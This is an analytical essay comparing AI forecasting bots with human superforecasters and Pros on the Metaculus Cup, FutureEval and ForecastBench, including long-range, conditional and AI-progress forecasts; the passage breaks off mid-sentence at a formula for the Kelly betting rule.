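If the Cup had sixty serious contenders, about fifty humans and ten bots, and luck alone determined their places, an average of one or two of the spring's top ten would return to the top ten in the summer. Four or more would return only about 5% of the time. Four were in the top ten in July. This is somewhat weaker evidence against luck than the 5% suggests, because many questions were still open, but three of the four were also in the top five in late August, and one of them, Mantic's bot, finished in the top two.

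Mantic has the longest run of good results, with its bot finishing in the top ten for four seasons in a row, starting with Summer 2025. If sixty contenders were equally skilled, each would have a 1 in 1,296 chance of making the top ten four times in a row, and the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 5%. Luck is an even less likely explanation than this suggests, because Mantic's places were mostly well inside the top ten.

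Benshindel's record is good evidence of human skill for the same reason. A person who was still second in late August after a strong spring is probably about as good as the bots ranked on either side. Gardner quotes Ben Shindel, a materials scientist who came third in a recent Cup. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup, so Gardner must mean a different one, possibly the summer Cup, in which a human finished third. The result therefore may not add another season to this record.

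Preseen-Chestnut's fall from third to 40th is a good reason not to judge any forecaster by one season, but it does not prove that its spring result was luck. If its skill stayed the same and each season's total had a standard deviation of 290 points, the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 410.

### What three places in the top five add

Bots finished first, second and fifth, which is stronger evidence of skill than a single win, but how much stronger depends on how many serious bots took part. The table covers different numbers of bots, assuming fifty committed humans and equal skill among all entrants.

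| Serious bots in the Cup | Chance that a bot wins | Chance that bots take at least three of the top five places |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 3% |
| 30 | 38% | 27% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

Three places in the top five would be strong evidence that the serious bots were better than the typical committed human if only ten of them entered, but no evidence if fifty did. The number of serious bots is not public. Two counts of the spring field differ by about 150, and the difference may be bots, but many of them were probably simple ones with little chance of placing high.

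The three results are also not fully independent, because many bots use the same few language models. If those models happened to be right about one important event that most people misjudged, several bots would rise in the rankings together.

Results from other contests help rule out luck for particular bots. Cassi's bot, which was fourth on August 20, also came sixth in the spring bot tournament. On ForecastBench, Cassi's system scored slightly better than superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for that lead, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least as large 41% of the time. The lead is therefore no evidence that Cassi's system is better than superforecasters, but a weak system would be very unlikely to score so close to them.

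### The Fall 2026 season

The next Cup will test whether the summer's leading bots can repeat their success. It ends on January 1, 2027, so there are no final standings yet. Metaculus listed only five questions when the season began, and any ranking before the end will depend on which questions happen to resolve first.

If luck alone decided places among sixty contenders, the chance of the summer's top two bots both returning to the top ten would be about 1 in 40. Both returning would therefore be strong evidence of skill. If one of them dropped out of the top ten, that would be much weaker evidence against it, since even the best forecaster in a close field can have a poor season.

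## Bots against professional forecasters in controlled tests

Two testing programmes compare bots with the best human forecasters more directly than the Cup does. Metaculus runs FutureEval, which gives bots and Pro forecasters the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. By the summer of 2026, the leading bots' results were too close to the humans' for either test to show which were better. This does not prove that the two groups are equally good, and the best individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

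### How FutureEval works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season. Metaculus released a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. The questions included the average US petrol price in April and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. Metaculus drew 100 of the 327 questions, largely at random, and also gave them to ten Pros. One was too ambiguous to resolve, which left 99 for the comparison.

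The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period. Neither group could see the other's forecasts. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, which may have helped them. The bots had the advantage of searching the news just before the deadline, while a Pro who answered on the first day might have missed later developments. Only forecasts standing at the close counted, so the bots gained nothing from the constant updating that helps them in the Cup.

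Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. If it had used the shared questions, it would have picked some bots that got lucky on them, and the team would have looked better than it was. Four of the ten still finished outside the top twenty when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together on the shared questions. One of the four was laertes, which led the Cup on August 20.

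On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On numeric questions, it is the average of their probability curves. Metaculus then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%, the bots score −22 if it happens. If it does not happen, they score +47, because they gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it only 25%.

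### The scores since 2024

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season with a Pro comparison. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the score into the probability the bots would have given the correct answer if the Pros had given it 80%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
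| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

In the first season, the bots' forecasts were less internally consistent than the Pros'. Metaculus' *Can AI outpredict humans* describes a test with related questions, in which the probabilities of two outcomes should have added up to the probability of a third. On average, the Pros' median forecasts added up to 1.02 times the right total, and the bot team's to 1.24 times. A team with the bots' average error would give an event a 50% chance and the two ways it could happen a combined 62%.

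The scores showed no improvement over the first four seasons, though Metaculus notes that the intervals were wide enough for the true gap to have been about 15 points throughout. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the score rose by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The change from spring to summer was only one point, and Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784, so it is no evidence of further progress.

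The two teams nearly tied on average logarithmic score in the spring, although the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur in only about one season in a hundred. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the Pros seem to have been slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few.

### Why a small gap does not prove equality

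The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so equally accurate teams would finish at least that far apart by chance about 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate, because the p-value would also be high if the Pros were truly 3 points better but had an unlucky season.

The range of plausible gaps is more informative. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the summer interval in the table. If the Pros gave an outcome 80%, the bots would give it 75% at one end of that interval and 85% at the other. Either difference would matter to someone who relied on hundreds of forecasts.

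The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is also less precise, with a wider interval. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise spring score, gives a Pro lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4 points to a bot lead of 2. This estimate is rough because the bots changed between the seasons.

The published spring and summer p-values are not directly comparable, because the spring test was one-sided, checking only whether the Pros were better, while the summer test was two-sided. The spring p-value was 0.247, and would have been about 0.49 on a two-sided test.

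To show that the teams are equal, Metaculus would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal, then ask enough questions for the whole interval to fit within that margin. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, a margin of 2 points either way would require at least 320 questions, which is more than three seasons of shared questions.

### Individual Pros and individual bots

The Pros have a clearer lead as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and only GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas beat the tenth. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 peer points per question, compared with 20.5 for GreeneiBot2, the highest-placed bot.

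In summer, Wilson found that four of the ten Pros beat every bot and that Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine. The best bots probably improved, but the larger field also gave bots more chances to place high by luck. Individual Pros may have been lucky too, so Metaculus regards the team comparison as more rigorous.

Combining forecasts evidently helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. Metaculus lists spring scores on the shared questions for six of the ten bots on the team. Those six averaged about 18 points, more than 4 below the average Pro, but as a team the bots were only 1.25 points behind the Pros. This is probably because the Pros had already seen each other's forecasts, so their errors were more alike and fewer of them cancelled out. The individual ranking also somewhat favors the Pros, since each of them could learn from nine others while every bot worked alone.

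Most of the benefit of combining bots comes from the first few good ones. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at about fifty bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

A very large team does badly because its forecast is the median and most bots are mediocre. If 20 strong bots give an event a 90% chance and 254 weaker ones give it about 70%, the median is about 70%. As a team, all 274 bots scored slightly worse in the summer than the ten best bots did in the first comparison, two years earlier. The near-parity with the Pros therefore applies only to a small, carefully selected group of bots.

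### Results by type of question

The bots improved against the professionals on every type of question, but least on yes-or-no questions. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team's score rose by about 12 points on yes-or-no questions, 27 on numeric questions and 28 on multiple-choice questions. Numeric questions were the only type on which the bots finished ahead.

Bots can shape their probability curves more precisely than people can on the website, so some of their lead on numeric questions may not reflect better foresight. Metaculus's software also rejects bots' numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst errors, although the website prevents people from making such forecasts too. The spring comparison included only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises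 readers not to give the differences much weight.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench has many more questions than FutureEval, with 500 in each round, but all are yes-or-no. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. AI systems forecast before the outcomes are known, so they cannot have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes.

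Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters lacked this protection. Alur and colleagues, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.108 for the AIA Forecaster on two old ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. *AI Forecasting in 2026* calls this the most careful of these studies but does not accept it as proof.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench come from a single round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each type of question makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

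Today's AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered, so the Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative number means they beat the market.

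To make the result easier to read, the Institute adds back the average market score across all questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and converts the sum to a scale that it calls the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market score))

For the superforecasters, this gives 75.6. Perfect foresight would earn 100, and always answering 50% would earn 50.

### The parity result of July 2026

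AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. Dataset questions were the easier half for AI systems, since software is good at looking up long data series and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, and the superforecasters kept a clear lead on them into the spring.

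Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system at 75.8. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on June 29. The table shows both dates and the score that the market price would have earned.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
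| Leading AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' index fell, although none of their forecasts changed, because the questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which lowered the whole scale. This affected everyone, so it cannot explain why an AI system overtook the superforecasters. In April, the best AI system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but by August, Cassi's system was more than 4 points ahead of it.

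The Institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values get smaller further down the ranking, so they probably measure how far each system fell short of the superforecasters overall, rather than Cassi's lead on market questions.

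That lead was tiny in any case. In Dominus's August figures, the adjusted scores were −0.0220 for Cassi's system and −0.0173 for the superforecasters. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, more than twice the difference. The Institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. As with FutureEval, they do not show that AI and human forecasters are exactly equal.

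Parity came earlier than most forecasts had suggested. In October 2025, the Institute extended the trend to estimate a date of November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts were about beating the superforecasters, which AI has not clearly done.

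### A human benchmark from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, rejected the parity claim within days. In *Not So Fast*, it mainly objected that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute includes the same point in its own caveats, where it says its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

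The extrapolation would be unfair if the superforecasters happened to answer questions where beating the market was unusually easy or hard. Dominus checked this by reweighting the questions to match the wider pool, which changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The reweighting doesn't account for the possibility that superforecasters would do better now, for instance because they have better AI tools.

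FutureEval avoids the problem by collecting new Pro forecasts for each comparison, and Good Judgment praises it for this. In July, the company also cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had led every comparison by a large margin. The statement was correct then but covered only the seasons through the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus published the spring result in September and the summer result in December. Comparisons with new human forecasts now support much the same conclusion as those with old ones, so the age of ForecastBench's benchmark is a weak reason to doubt that the best bots are close to the best humans.

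Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who raised another objection, that with enough AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Dominus's figures support this. Of 527 entries, 90 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage over the market, about two would still appear to beat it by chance. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median.

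Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve separate treatment because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Cassi's high place in the spring bot tournament is better evidence that its forecasting ability is real.

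### Forecasters working alone

The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says that this is not how superforecasters normally work, and that randomized trials in Tetlock's research project found that teams were more accurate than individuals. ForecastBench may therefore underestimate how accurate a team of superforecasters could be.

The comparison also gives the humans an advantage because it sets a single AI system against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised this objection. Many AI systems also combine several forecasts, but these are often less independent than forecasts from different people.

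FutureEval is fairer on both counts. It compares ten Pros with ten bots, and the Pros can read each other's forecasts and exchange arguments. Even so, the Pros' lead was too small to confirm. Three days of comments may be less effective than the structured teamwork that Good Judgment sells, so a well-run team might do better. Allowing more updates would probably help the bots more than the humans.

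### Copied market prices

AI systems on ForecastBench have access to a market price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due. An earlier post by the Institute reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices (1 is a perfect correlation). Good Judgment argues that the leading systems may also be repeating the market's forecasts with a few extra steps.

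A high correlation doesn't prove copying, because half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with the market on most of those. But the price clearly matters a great deal. The Institute runs its own plain models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged.

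| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Plain models that cannot see the price | 51.5 |
| Plain models that can see the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the plain models did little better than always answering 50%. When they were given the price, they still did worse than they would have by copying it. About three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than a system that simply copied the price would. Good Judgment's suspicion of copying is therefore reasonable for most entries, although a similar score does not prove that a system copied anything.

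Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price the entries had been shown, but they had been shown a price that was ten days older and less accurate. Some of the 442 may have improved on the older price without matching the newer one.

Copying the market price cannot explain the scores of the best systems, because a forecaster that only copied it would score almost 6 points less than Cassi's system. The superforecasters could also see the price. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", and another described moving towards the crowd's view. ForecastBench's market questions therefore measure how much a forecaster can improve on an existing price, and Cassi's system improved on it about as much as the superforecasters did.

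The result is weaker evidence about questions that no market covers, which are often the ones a company or government would pay for. FutureEval comes closer to testing those, because the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts and have only 90 minutes to answer. But some of the questions also appear on Metaculus's main site, so both teams may occasionally have had a crowd forecast to consult.

### The choice of questions

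Finally, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench uses the wrong questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions, because sports and climate records supply most of what a forecaster needs. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data.

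FutureEval only partly answers this. Metaculus's staff select and edit its questions, and many are about decisions by particular companies and governments. But others are about petrol prices, car deliveries or global temperatures, and all of them resolve within months. In spring, the bots led on numeric questions and trailed on the other types. This fits Good Judgment's view that machines do best where data are plentiful, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

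Good Judgment says language models have not matched its superforecasters in its client work. That would be the most relevant evidence, but the company calls the sample small and gives no scores. It has proposed an open competition in which decision makers choose the questions, forecasters can update their answers, and the public can follow humans and AI systems on the same dashboard.

The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, with updated dataset questions and a new type of question about quantities. Alexander was still relying on the July result when he cited ForecastBench on November 19 as evidence that AI had caught up with the best humans. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if it follows the old design, because the human forecasts would again start going out of date as soon as the superforecasters submitted them.

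## Short-range, long-range and conditional questions

Because Metaculus ranks entrants at the end of each season, the Cup tests only forecasts that look a few weeks or months ahead. Companies and governments also ask about events ten or twenty years away, and about what would change if they chose one policy over another. There is much less evidence on how well bots answer these questions.

### What short questions reward

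Most things do not change much in three months, so a forecaster can do well on short-range questions by expecting the status quo. The table shows this for an event with a 10% chance of happening in any year. The last column gives the peer points that a forecaster loses on average by thinking the yearly chance is only 5%.

| Time until the deadline | True chance | Forecast at 5% a year | Average loss |
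|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| 1 year | 10% | 5% | 2 points |
| 5 years | 41% | 23% | 8 points |
| 14 years | 77% | 51% | 14 points |

If the event were a war, a bot that poorly understood what causes wars could score almost as well as an expert on the three-month question, but not on the 14-year one.

Fast reactions to news also help on short-range questions, but only if the forecaster judges correctly how much the news matters. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models news articles made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. Some models put too much weight on rumours or the latest events, and some stopped following the question's definitions.

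Good Judgment argues that superforecasters are better at resisting this. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards an end to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company also cites a Financial Times test on the Fed's decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. Moving from 92% to 100% gains only about 8 points under the Cup's formula. Good Judgment also chose examples that favour the service it sells.

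### Accuracy at longer horizons

The main comparisons between bots and top human forecasters combine short-range and long-range questions, so they cannot show whether the bots match the humans on the long-range ones. Studies that test language models without comparing them to humans give mixed results.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with market prices on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live prediction markets. Well before a question resolved, several leading models were more accurate than the market. Close to resolution, the market was more accurate because traders absorbed breaking news faster. In sports, traders may be watching the match while the market is still open. Bots react faster than most human rivals in the Cup, but a few alert traders can move a market's price.

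*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), which tests time series forecasts, found the opposite pattern. Using only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 beat a simple method that repeats the last seasonal pattern, but the advantage disappeared at longer horizons. With the same background information, an agent with forecasting tools had 4.6% lower error than GPT-5.6 Sol at short horizons and 22.9% lower error at long ones. A bot with a good scaffold may therefore lose less accuracy than a plain model as the horizon lengthens.

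Errors normally grow with the horizon, even for a perfect forecaster, because the future becomes less certain. To separate this uncertainty from language models' own mistakes, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked 24 models about simulated worlds. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the same starting point to measure how often each outcome occurred, then counted only the error beyond that of a forecaster who knew those frequencies.

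This excess error still grew. On numerical questions in the city-building game Micropolis, it rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In the strategy game Freeciv, it more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210. Some of the excess error may come from details missing from the written reports the models received.

The models also underestimated how high quantities could go. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but in Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical US measles cases, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

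People also struggle at long range. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that the accuracy of political experts in his earlier research fell towards chance about five years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. These results cover only about three years, and a tie between the two groups does not show that either was accurate.

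### The common cold in 2040

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a much longer-range question. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked FutureSearch's bot how likely the US infection rate was to halve by 2040. The bot gave 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording.

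FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The bot reasoned that several things had to go right. Scientists would need to defeat more than 200 viruses after 50 years of failed vaccine efforts. The project would have to get its products through trials and into wide use by 2040, on a budget of less than $500 million. Enough people would have to use them even though colds are mild, and someone would have to measure the fall in colds, which the US does not routinely count.

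Small changes in the chance of each step have a large effect on the overall chance. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is about 6%. It is about 3% if each step has a 40% chance and 13% if each has a 60% chance. The bot also noted that its low estimate assumed no dramatic acceleration from AI, which could make several steps easier at once.

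The three forecasts agree closely, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate. The forecasters could all read the same public sources, and the two bots may rely on similar language models. All three could have relied on the same history of failed vaccines and misjudged how far it applies to new methods. Their agreement is better evidence that a bot can reproduce a superforecaster's answer cheaply.

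Even the outcome in 2040 will be weak evidence of who was right. If infections do not halve, a forecaster who said 7% will have given that outcome a 93% chance, while one who said 20% will have given it an 80% chance, so the outcome is only 1.16 times as likely under the lower forecast. Testing whether bots are reliable 14 years ahead would require many such questions and a 14-year wait for the answers.

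Alexander also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not accept these forecasts. He admitted that this looked bad, because he expected other people to be too stubborn to trust the bots. He argued that the question was unlike those on which bots have proved accurate, and that AI experts had sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

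There is no general sign that language models underestimate the chance of unlikely events. In Micropolis, Lee and colleagues chose events with an average true chance of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation was inevitable because the researchers chose events they knew to be rare, and the models did no research. Still, the models usually forecast too high, the opposite of the error Alexander suspected.

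For a donor, the chance of a treaty matters less than how much a donation would change it. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 3% might be well worth funding, but an ordinary forecast does not show whether a campaign would have that effect.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast gives the difference that the other event would make. Alexander illustrates this with the 2026 US congressional elections. A bad economy in 2027 could be more likely if the Democrats win, even if they do no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president could both help them win and continue into the following year.

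An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak before the election. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a weak economy in 2027 is 60% if the economy was weak before the election and 20% if it was strong.

| | If the Democrats win | If the Republicans win |
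|---|---|---|
| Chance that the economy was already weak | 67% | 25% |
| Chance of a weak economy in 2027 | 47% | 30% |
| The same, if the economy was weak before the election | 60% | 60% |
| The same, if it was strong before the election | 20% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecasts are 47% and 30%. A voter who treated the 17-point gap as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because the election result makes no difference in this example. The last two rows show this by comparing cases in which the economy started the same.

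Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested that bots could produce causal forecasts by making conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the country is at war, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a bot. The method works only if the list includes every important factor that affects both the election and the economy. The list should also leave out the election's consequences. For example, comparing only cases with the same tax policy in 2027 would hide any effect the winners had on the economy through taxes. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

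FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. Mantic, for example, has forecast company revenue under 50 scenarios. If a company's revenue forecasts with and without a scenario differ, the scenario is not necessarily the cause of the difference. Customers may miss this because a conditional forecast looks like advice on what to do.

### Tests in simulated worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the systems did not seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They would not guess how it compared with the average smart person.

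Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. In November 2026, Alexander described the Institute's plan to test them in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure the effect directly. The study Lee and colleagues published that month used Freeciv only for conditional questions, and tested causal ones in a disease simulator called Starsim.

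The Freeciv test used eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilizations. The language models read a report on a game at turn 60 and estimated the chance of a later event. They then learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and forecast the same event again. The correct answer was how often the event occurred in replays of the game in which that fact was true. The table converts each score on the second forecasts into the error that, if made on every question, would produce that score.

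| Forecast | Equivalent error |
|---|---|
| Average language model, told the fact | 34 percentage points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 25 percentage points |
| True overall chance, ignoring the fact | 12 percentage points |

None of the 24 models beat the base rate, and giving them the fact made their forecasts very slightly worse on average. When the fact changed the true chance by more than 5 percentage points, they still moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

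No model beat the base rate on ordinary Freeciv questions of medium probability either, so conditional questions may not have been the main difficulty. The models may have had too little information about how these games develop.

The models did better on the causal questions. Lee and colleagues described an epidemic on day 20 among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many more would catch the disease by day 40 or 60, first without a vaccine and then supposing that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received one on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But on the questions without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information.

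The vaccine questions were probably easier because the prompt stated that the vaccine cut the risk of infection by 95% per exposure, while a government considering a new tax has no such figure. The study had no human forecasters. The researchers mostly used the models' lowest reasoning settings, so specialized bots might do much better. More capable models tended to score higher on both kinds of question, which fits the experts' expectation of gradual improvement.

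### Forecasts of AI progress

Both people and bots have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved one in September by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up".

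Earlier forecasts had also put such a result far in the future. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

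One explanation is bad luck, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. Alexander reports that some experts do not think there is a problem to explain. But forecasters made many other errors in the same direction. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. These errors are not independent, because faster progress in AI would cause all of them, but they are still hard to dismiss as bad luck on a single question.

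The wording of questions explains some of the low forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who gave AI a 2% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. He read the question as requiring official recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. On that reading, OpenAI's solution cannot count before 2028, and his 2% may be a good forecast. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its median in June 2026 was December 2035. Wording is less likely to explain the 5% forecast, because even 5% would have been far too high if that question had required the Clay Institute's recognition within the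 year.

Forecasters may also have relied on the wrong base rate. Mayland estimated that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, which gives a little under a 1% chance per year that any of the remaining six will be solved. A forecast of 5% was several times higher, but the base rate came from human mathematicians and provided little information about a new kind of solver.

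Todd blames his own errors on misread trends. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also projected test scores linearly instead of on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the next equal step would take the score to 8%, not 6%. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

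Forecasters may also have given too little weight to what people inside AI companies said. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. A different company found the solution, but Hassabis's timing was nearly right. Todd found that company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. An outsider in 2025 could reasonably have suspected them of exaggerating to attract investors.

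People who foresaw rapid progress in AI have been less successful at predicting its politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of forecasts about AI, held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Forecasters can extend a trend line to predict computing power, but not diplomacy. This weakens Alexander's case for trusting AI experts over the bots on a US-China treaty, which depends more on the two governments than on the technology.

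## Trading on AI forecasts and the effect on prediction markets

A bot can make money on a prediction market without beating the best human forecasters if it finds contracts whose prices are wrong by more than the cost of trading. The best bots can probably do this in some small markets, but most of the public evidence of profits comes from companies that sell forecasts.

### From accuracy to profit

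Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true chance is 60%. The buyer makes 50 cents six times out of ten and loses 50 cents the other four times, for an average profit of 10 cents.

The Kelly rule gives the share of capital a trader should stake to make it grow fastest over many bets. For a probability p and a price c, it is:

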